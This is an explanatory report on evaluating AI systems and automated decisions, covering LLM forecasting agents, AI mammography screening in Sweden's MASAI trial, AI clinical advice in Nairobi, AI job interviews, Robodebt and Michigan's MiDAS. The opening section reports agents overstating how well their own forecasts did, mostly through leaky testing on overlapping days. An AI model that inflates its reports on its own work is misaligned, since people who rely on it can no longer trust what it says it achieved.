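*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. The agents built forecasting programs from real market data with the names and dates removed, and the researchers scored the forecasts on four later periods of about a year each. In a second experiment, the agents also staked virtual money on their forecasts. Opus 5.5 agents increased their balance by 20.2% on average and GPT-5.6 Sol agents by 2.2%, but these are contest payouts, not investment returns. No agent in the controlled experiments beat the benchmark forecast built by the platform's research team. The researchers run that platform, so an outside test would be welcome.

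Stronger models forecast somewhat better when they were free to choose their approach. The median correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.134 for Fable 5.1 and 0.108 for the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Fable's agents also assessed their own work more accurately. In 162 runs, the agent reported how well its forecasts had done in its own tests. The reported correlation was more than 0.2 too high in 39 of these runs, none of them Fable's. In most of the 39, the agent had tested its program on randomly chosen days. Each forecast covered 20 days of returns, so the outcomes for neighboring days revealed much of the outcome for a test day.

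In a practice period before the four scored years, 96% of the forecasting programs did worse than chance. But 98% did better than chance in every scored year, so an owner who had judged them on the practice period would have discarded nearly all of them.

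## AI in breast screening and clinic visits

The main difficulty in breast screening is that the important outcome is rare, whereas with trading agents it was luck. Fewer than two in every 1,000 women screened in Sweden get an all-clear and then learn within about two years that they have breast cancer. A trial therefore needs roughly 100,000 women to find out whether a new way of reading the images misses many more cancers than the old one. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was that large, and its researchers published results in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

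### One reader or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), because the second catches some cancers that the first misses. Many countries don't have enough radiologists to continue this. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

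In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots after first looking at the mammogram without them. The hospital delegated to Transpara, an image-reading program rather than an agent built on a language model, the decision of how much human attention each woman's mammogram would get. Radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

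The AI scores separated high-risk mammograms from low-risk ones well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found. Among those with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for every cancer they found.

### More cancers found

The 2023 report was a safety check on the first 80,000 women. The researchers worried that a single reader would miss too many cancers, and were prepared to stop the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, or 244 cancers against 203. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI. Lång and colleagues estimate that this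 would free one radiologist for 4.6 months, at 50 mammograms an hour.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted the cancers found in all the women. The AI group had 338 and the control group had 262, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms hardly differed, at 772 and 765. The researchers suggest that the gain grew after the first report because the radiologists had become used to working with the AI.

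A hospital can count detected cancers soon after the screening, which makes detection an early measure. The trial's main outcome took two more years.

### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. Some involve reading errors that stay hidden until the cancer is diagnosed. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Other interval cancers were not visible on the earlier images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed earlier images of 46 women with interval cancers, taken with a layered form of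 mammography, and judged the images of 19 women to be truly normal.

MASAI was mainly designed to test whether an AI procedure with about half the reading would miss many more cancers. The researchers therefore ran a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20%, so the AI procedure would pass if the results ruled out an increase in interval cancers of 20% or more. Choosing the margin means judging how many extra missed cancers could be acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time.

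In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the AI rate to the control rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI procedure passed because the whole interval was below 1.20. To show that AI reduces interval cancers, the whole interval would have had to be below 1.00.

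The trial passed narrowly. The AI group had 82 interval cancers, and with 84 the upper limit would have been about 1.21. Interval cancers are so rare that the trial could rule out a 20% increase only if the AI group happened to have about 11% fewer than the control group, so a procedure exactly as good as two readers would probably have failed.

### The "12% reduction"

A ratio of 0.88 means the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, and many reports presented this difference as an effect of the AI. Examples are ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a press text from the journal, and the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026) by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, repeated the figure but also quoted the researchers as saying that the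 study "was not powered to show superiority". HealthDay (2026) correctly called the result "noninferior".

The trial's best estimate is a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The two groups had 82 and 93 cases, and chance alone would typically make counts of this size differ by about that much. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

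Reports also mentioned 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), with a confidence interval from roughly half as many to 8% more. This finding adds little support to the overall result, because these women are already included in the totals of 82 and 93.

A larger trial, EDITH, has begun and will invite nearly 700,000 women in the United Kingdom, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If they all took part in two equal groups, and interval cancers were as common as in MASAI, the trial would have about a 60% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in these cancers.

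A health service short of radiologists may not need to wait for that, because MASAI is reasonable evidence that AI can cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a large increase in missed cancers.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The researchers could not have known from the 29% rise in detection alone whether it helped anyone. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that the woman would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding such a cancer, which is called overdiagnosis, exposes her to surgery, radiation or drugs for no benefit, but it still raises the detection rate.

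The MASAI figures show how large the uncertainty is:

| Cancers | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 338 | 262 | 76 more |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | 11 fewer |
| Total | 420 | 355 | 65 more |

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. If the AI had only found cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, the totals would be about equal. The AI group's total is 65 higher, which chance would not readily explain, so most of the extra cancers must be ones that would have appeared after two years or never. Finding a cancer that would have appeared later may save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have appeared can only harm her.

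Later screening rounds could help distinguish cancers found early from harmless ones. If the AI mostly found cancers early, the next screening should find fewer in the AI group than in the control group. If it mostly found harmless cancers, the control group's total will stay lower unless its own later screening finds them too.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening catches, has the same weakness. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. But if the AI had found its 76 extra cancers and its group had still had 93 interval cancers, as many as the control group, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78%.

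In the first report, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the control group. Lång and colleagues said this could be a concern because some in situ cancers never spread. The full results were more reassuring. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the ones most likely to be harmless, and about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade whose cells look least abnormal.

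An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the small, invasive cancers as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis". That is plausible for many of them, but nobody can check it patient by patient, because doctors treat nearly every cancer they find and rarely learn what an untreated one would have done. This is another case of selective labels, and it helps explain why estimates of overdiagnosis differ so widely (Chaltiel and Hill, *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening vary between 0% and over 50%*).

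No one knows yet whether the AI procedure prevents deaths, either. MASAI did not compare deaths, and two years would have been too short to do so, although Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* says that AI has now been shown to improve the outcomes of patients with breast cancer. In the same article, Lång calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". She may be right, but heart-rhythm drugs once improved a trusted surrogate measure while killing patients.

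By the time anyone can count deaths, hospitals will be using other versions of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version in the trial with a newer one on past images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the trial version.

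### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Researchers in Kenya have compared an early and a later measure of AI advice within the same clinics. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025, Penda gave a random half of its officers at each of 15 clinics a tool called AI Consult. The officer makes every decision, but OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks the notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines as the officer fills in a patient's record. The screen shows green if the model finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer may open, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge.

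*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the AI. In the main study period, the doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

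Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda got answers for only about 39% of the visits, and patients who answer may differ from those who don't.

The ratings could still be right, because the study was too small to detect even the full benefit they could imply. Suppose treatment errors were the only reason patients stayed ill, so that 13% fewer errors meant 13% fewer people still unwell. The share still unwell would then fall from 4.3% to about 3.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the researchers would have needed roughly 20,000 answers in each group, and they had fewer than 8,000.

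There are other reasons to doubt that benefits to patients would match the ratings. Judging by the published figures, the doctors found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better a week later. Many coughs and fevers clear up whatever the clinician does. Some errors, such as failing to treat high blood pressure, may also do harm that a call eight days later can't detect.

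The raters saw only the written record, and the AI encouraged officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. An officer could therefore get a better rating by recording more, without giving better care. The largest improvement, 32%, was in taking the patient's history, where a fuller note would help most.

When the researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, as the rater, treatment errors fell by 22% instead of the 13% found by human raters. They acknowledge that this may be because an AI had already checked the notes in the AI group, so officers may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. Their disagreement makes the estimates noisier, but it should not favour the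 AI, because the doctors didn't know which group they were rating.

Patients' behaviour can be misleading too. Among patients who had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that measured quality by how few patients went elsewhere could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

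### A trial with nearly complete follow-up

A second trial at Penda fixed the problem of missing answers. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost touch with only about 1% of them. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Independent doctors, who also didn't know the groups, judged each possible case.

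Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the AI multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this estimate corresponds to about 23% fewer of them.

The control group did slightly better in the raw figures, but the AI group did better after adjustment, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 585 patients saw officers without the AI and 90 saw officers with it, while at another 401 saw officers without it and 1,088 saw officers with it. If failures were more common at clinics where officers with the AI saw most of the patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Adjustment is the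 right approach, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on it. Michigan Public (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and explained that it was not statistically significant, but readers could not have known from the report that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

Ratings were again better in the AI group. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Yet the researchers found little improvement when they looked at particular decisions. Among the feverish patients whose treatment they checked, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group were correctly given antibiotics or correctly given none. Officers with the AI were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or to start treating it. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so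 a modest benefit is still possible, but there was no sign of the improvement one would expect from the ratings.

The most tangible gain was financial. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the language model cost 4 cents.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a true reduction of 23% would take roughly 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as they had. Hospital admissions and deaths were even rarer than treatment failures, and 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

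## Job interviews conducted by AI

The researchers in Nairobi could phone almost every patient in their second trial. Employers can't follow up job applicants this way, because they only find out how well someone works after hiring them. In a large experiment with AI interviewers in the Philippines, about nine in ten applicants never received an offer, so nobody knows how they would have done in the job.

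Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran the experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 67,056 eligible applications. A computer randomly assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

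The AI introduced itself as an AI and followed the recruiters' interview guide, which lists up to 14 topics and allows follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of their English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer the job, so the firm delegated only the gathering of information.

### From application to a month's work

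The table follows the two main groups to the end of the first month. The percentages come from the researchers' counts, and each is a share of the row above.

| Stage | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 1,179 (8.7%) | 3,904 (9.7%) |
| Accepted it | 1,104 (93.6%) | 3,604 (92.3%) |
| Started the job | 763 (69.1%) | 2,653 (73.6%) |
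| Still employed after a month | 626 (82.0%) | 2,172 (81.9%) |

Per applicant, the AI group had 12% more offers, 18% more starts and 17% more people still employed after a month. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 28%, calculated from the counts. All these figures include the 5% of AI interviews in which the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI and the 7% in which the software failed, and excluding those applicants would have made the AI's results look better.

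Jabarian and Henkel also looked only at applicants who had accepted an offer, and found that those in the AI group were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The 17% figure measures lasting employees per applicant, so it can rise simply because recruiters make more offers. A client company with 100 training places to fill would care more about the 6% figure, which measures lasting employees per accepted offer.

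The 6% is weaker evidence that the AI caused the difference. Random assignment made the two groups of applicants alike, but not the two groups of people who accepted offers, because recruiters had chosen them based on different interviews.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's business school, describes the 6% as an advantage among people who accepted an offer and started the job. But the counts show that about 82% of starters in each group stayed for a month, so the AI group had no advantage among starters. It led among accepters because fewer of its accepters dropped out before the job began, when many recruits fail to turn up for training or don't pass the client's checks.

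Most of the 17% gain comes from the extra offers. *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, from the newsletter empiricrafting, describes retention as rising in proportion to offers, which is nearly right. At least a month's employment followed 53% of offers in the human group and 56% in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The extra recruits in the AI group seem to have stayed at about the usual rate. For every 13,557 applicants, the AI group produced about 134 more starters than the human group and 108 more people who stayed a month, or roughly 81% of the extra starters. If the AI had made weak applicants look better and recruiters had lowered their standards without noticing, the extra recruits should have left sooner than the others. The result is reasonable evidence against that explanation, although the trial could have missed a fall of up to three percentage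 points in the share of starters who stayed.

The gain might be smaller at other employers. PSG's recruiters judge each applicant against a quality bar, and its clients constantly need new staff, so recruiters could make more offers when they saw more good interviews. An employer with only 50 vacancies can't hire more than 50 people, so it could gain from AI interviews only by choosing better people or losing fewer of them before their first day.

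### Longer follow-up and productivity

Jabarian and Henkel revised their paper in 2026 and followed the recruits for longer. Eightfold sells an AI interviewer, and its blog post *Hiring heroes* puts the AI group's advantage in retention at 16% to 18% over periods of up to four months. Unlike the early gains from the Chinese lender's software upgrades, the advantage evidently did not fade.

Eightfold presents this as a sign that AI finds people who stay longer. But if the figures cover all applicants, as their size suggests, a simpler explanation is that the AI group had 18% more starters. If those starters left at the same rate as everyone else, the group would still have about 18% more employees four months later.

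Jabarian and Henkel's revision also compares how well the recruits worked, and its abstract reports "no decline in the productivity of hired workers". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI recruitment, adds that only some of the recruits had performance records. The three productivity measures also covered different sets of workers and months. None showed a significant difference, which makes a large drop in quality unlikely but is weaker evidence that the recruits were equally good.

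### What the recruiters expected

After the experiment, 173 of the firm's recruiters predicted its results. Among them, 48% expected lower retention among applicants interviewed by AI, 39% expected no difference and 13% expected higher retention. They were also too pessimistic about job offers, as 36% predicted fewer and 15% predicted more.

The recruiters were familiar with the tool, since 133 of them had evaluated AI interviews. In the experiment, recruiters gave higher scores to applicants the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves. Yet 61% of those surveyed expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

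One likely reason is that a recruiter sees applicants one at a time and has no comparison group. Her successful candidates go to work for another company, so she may not hear how long they stay. Recruiters also had a reason to hope the AI would do badly, since it was doing part of their job.

Applicants' opinions would not have predicted the result either. On a ten-point scale, they rated their willingness to recommend the firm at 8.97 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey.

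Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because it collected more useful information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, against 5.5 for the recruiters, and covered at least ten topics twice as often. This is plausible, but recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves and had taken no part in the AI interviews they judged. They also ended many more interviews early than the AI did because the applicant failed some requirement. The firm could have a second recruiter judge the human interviews to find out how much of the gain came from the AI's questioning.

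Readers may also want to know that Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's Chief AI Economist after the study ended.

### The applicants nobody hired

The experiment shows which interview procedure led to more employees who stayed, but not whether the recruiters turned down the right people, because the firm has no retention data on anyone it rejected. This is the selective labels problem, and it matters most when an employer has no randomised trial and checks a screening tool against the records of its own staff.

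A useless tool can easily look good in such a check. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs, and a program randomly gives half of them a high score and half a low score. The company hires the 500 high scorers, and 350 of them (70%) are still there after 90 days. The seller can truthfully advertise that 70% of the candidates the program recommended stayed, but about 70% of the rejected applicants would also have stayed if hired.

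A useful tool can also look harmful. Suppose the score is now informative, and the company also interviews every applicant. The company rejects only those with both a low score and a poor interview.

| Applicants (250 in each row) | Hired? | Would stay 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| High score, good interview | Yes | 200 (80%) |
| High score, poor interview | Yes | 125 (50%) |
| Low score, good interview | Yes | 175 (70%) |
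| Low score, poor interview | No | 100 (40%), but nobody finds out |

Among all applicants, 65% of high scorers would stay if hired, compared with 55% of low scorers. Among the people the company hired, 65% of high scorers stay, compared with 70% of low scorers. An analyst who has only the staff records would conclude that the company should avoid people with high scores.

The analyst goes wrong because low scorers were hired only if they had interviewed well, while high scorers were hired regardless. Collecting the same kind of data on a million applicants would only make the company more confident in the same misleading five-point gap. Rejected applicants are also unlikely to correct the record, because they can't prove how well they would have done the job. Patients who are refused insurance coverage, by contrast, can appeal and sometimes prove the refusal wrong.

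### Recording outcomes before screening begins

One remedy is to collect the scores for a while without using them. Suppose the company in the example at first hires everyone with a good interview and files the scores away unread. It hires 250 high scorers, of whom 80% stay, and 250 low scorers, of whom 70% stay. The difference is ten percentage points, which is the correct answer.

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) studied three large clients of a hiring platform in Mexico: a consumer goods company that hires warehouse and delivery workers, a coffee chain and a clothing retailer. When a client joins the platform, it at first keeps hiring as before. The new workers answer 42 questions in a WhatsApp chat about traits such as diligence, emotional control and willingness to follow rules, and the client records whether they are still employed after 90 days.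 The platform then builds a model that predicts retention from the answers, and the client starts using it to screen applicants.

The researchers had records of 8,119 workers from this early period. They could not get the platform's own models, so they built similar ones and tested each on workers who were not in its training data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen worker who stayed above a randomly chosen worker who left. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The models scored 0.855 at the consumer goods company, 0.891 at the coffee chain and 0.914 at the retailer.

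This method removes the distortion that arises when the score itself decides who gets hired, but it provides no data on applicants whom the old hiring process rejected. If the answers predict retention differently among those people, the model's predictions for them will be unreliable once it starts to screen everyone. Applicants may also answer more carefully than new employees, who have little to lose by admitting that they find instructions hard to follow.

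The accuracy is also surprisingly high for 42 questions about attitudes. Alidaee and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the same firm's workers, and the models' rankings of later applicants had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.45, so an applicant's rank depends a good deal on which workers were in the training data. The test workers were also hired in the same period as the training workers. Testing the models on people hired a year later would be more convincing, but the researchers have no retention data for the 172,242 applications received after screening began.

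### One firm's model at another firm

All three clients used the same questions and recorded the same outcome, so the researchers could test whether one firm's model worked at the others. It did no better than chance, so a warehouse that used the coffee chain's model would gain nothing over picking applicants at random. When the researchers applied the models to the same later applicants, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11.

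Among applicants with middling scores for emotional control, higher scores were associated with better retention at two of the firms and worse retention at the third. Alidaee and colleagues don't know why, and these associations don't show that changing a worker's emotional control would make her stay.

A seller's evidence from another company is not enough for an employer, even if it is sound and the outcome was actual retention. An early measure predicts a late outcome only among people and workplaces comparable to those that supplied the data. The employer would have to repeat the exercise with its own staff, which here means at least 90 days of hiring without the tool.

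The Philippine experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the AI interviewer did not apply a formula for retention, and the trial covered 43 client accounts in several industries. But all the jobs were in entry-level customer service, and one firm did all the recruiting. In the Chicago Booth article, Jabarian thinks today's voice AI is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

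### Passing another interview

Many studies of AI in hiring stop well before anyone starts work. *Better Together* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) randomly assigned 36,862 applicants to recruitment with or without AI assistance. Its main outcome was whether candidates passed a later interview with a human, and the pass rate was 20 percentage points higher with AI.

An employer can have that result as soon as the last interview ends, and it is useful if the aim is to save interviewers' time. But it is a flawed measure of good hiring, because both steps may reward the same thing. If the AI favours people who speak fluently about themselves, those people will probably impress the human interviewer too, whether or not they are good at the job. The Philippine trial would have had the same flaw if Jabarian and Henkel had stopped at job offers. They needed the retention data to answer the objection that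 the AI had merely made applicants look better.

Some evaluations stop even earlier. Zhao and Wei describe a candidate search tool that its developers tested online for nine working days. The test showed a 17% improvement in how often clicks led to further action. That result is evidence of how people used the tool, but not of whom they hired or how well those hires did. In the 40 works they reviewed, Zhao and Wei found much more evidence about matching and ranking candidates than about long-term outcomes.

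### A good hire for whom

PSG judges its recruits by whether they start the job and stay for a month. Retention matters to call centres because, by one estimate, up to 60% of American call centre workers leave each year, and the centres must recruit and train replacements. But a poor worker may stay for years, so the productivity records also matter, even though they are incomplete.

A departure doesn't always mean that the employer chose badly. Among recruits who left in the Philippine trial, about 59% in both groups went by choice, mainly for another job, study or family reasons. The firm's figures would show a woman who leaves after three weeks for better pay as a failure, though she may consider herself better off.

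How long people stay also depends on the employer. In the Mexican data, 66% of the coffee chain's new workers stayed beyond 90 days, compared with 36% at the consumer goods company. In a simple statistical model, knowing which firm a person worked for improved the prediction more than 20 times as much as knowing her seven trait scores. The firms offer different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't show that one is a better employer than the other. Still, a company that screens only for retention may favour people who can't easily find anything better, when it could have kept more of its staff by improving the job.

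Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi found that the interests of firms and applicants can conflict directly. They studied the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% of whom chose the AI. Those who chose the AI had lower test scores on average than those who chose a human, so a firm could treat the choice as a hint about ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the researchers' model of what would happen if firms did this. They judged the result for firms by the quality and retention of the people hired, and for workers by how many got jobs.

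If firms ignore the hint, they hire more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and firms lose. If firms use it, they choose more accurately and the stronger applicants benefit, but the weaker ones do worse than if they had been assigned an interviewer at random. These predictions come from a model fitted to the experiment, and no firm has yet tested them in a trial. An evaluator who looked only at retention would recommend using the hint and miss the applicants who were turned down because of it.

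## Automated decisions on benefits and medical coverage

Like patients who appeal against an insurer's refusal, people billed for overpaid benefits can sometimes prove the bill wrong, for example with old payslips. Officials can therefore count complaints and successful appeals, but those counts may be a poor measure of error.

Two government computer systems, one in Australia and one in Michigan, made errors on a huge scale before anyone stopped them. Both applied fixed rules written in advance, and neither was an AI agent, but the consequences of their errors were delayed in the same way. The system settled each case quickly, the agency recorded a debt or a fraud finding as a success, and the error emerged only after someone had the evidence and energy to contest it.

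### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on the person's earnings in that fortnight. Under the Robodebt scheme, the agency's software typically took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, often years later. If it got no adequate answer, it treated the average as the true income and demanded money back.

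Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. She owes nothing, but her average income over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the software uses that average to calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total.

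A mismatch between tax records and reported earnings is a sensible reason to investigate, because some people understate their income. Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and ministers announced that it was finding A$4.5 million of debt a day. In January 2017 the responsible minister, Christian Porter, defended the scheme by pointing out that about 169,000 letters had led to only 276 complaints, or 0.16%.

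That number is a poor measure of how many debts were wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Others probably assumed that the government had calculated their debts correctly. Some people appealed to the tribunal that hears welfare cases, which rejected income averaging in numerous rulings. But the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, and the agency went on averaging everyone else's income.

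The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had charged to Deanna Amato. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over four and a half years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined why government lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner had not stopped the scheme. Robodebt had been promised to save money, but running and unwinding it cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved.

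### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared workers' claims with employers' records. When they conflicted, it sent the worker a questionnaire to find out whether the worker had deliberately misled the agency. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding without anyone on staff reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, plus interest.

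Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. Meanwhile the agency appeared to be catching a lot of fraud. The fund that held its penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

After complaints and lawsuits, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and began to re-examine old ones. In a batch of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, 93% were wrong. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases dating from 2013 to 2015. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed in the first months of 2017. By August of that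 year it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Later estimates suggest that around 40,000 people were wrongly accused. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

During the pandemic, MiDAS made the opposite mistake and missed real fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told state auditors that nobody had programmed the software to decide several kinds of fraud on emergency federal claims, including the use of false documents. So a low number of fraud findings from MiDAS would not have meant there was little fraud. The agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* lists 162 people charged, 90 convictions and more than $90 million recovered.

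### Prior authorization

Many American health insurers require prior authorization, meaning they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Insurers increasingly use AI to help review these requests. The most detailed figures are for Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers receive a fixed sum for each member from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. An insurer keeps more of the money if it pays for less care, but it also has a legitimate reason to refuse treatments that don't help.

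The table's figures for 2024 and for traditional Medicare come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The 2025 figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so comparing them with the 2024 figures doesn't show a trend. The nursing care figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog.

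| Programme | Share of requests denied | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | 12% | Not available | 67% |
| Medicaid (for people on low incomes), private plans, 2025 | 14% | Not available | 47% |
| Federal marketplace plans (which people buy for themselves), 2025 | 18% | Not available | 43% |
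| Medicare Advantage, admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |

These figures combine decisions made with and without AI, so they can't show whether AI makes better or worse decisions. Denial rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three requests per member to UnitedHealth's one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members.

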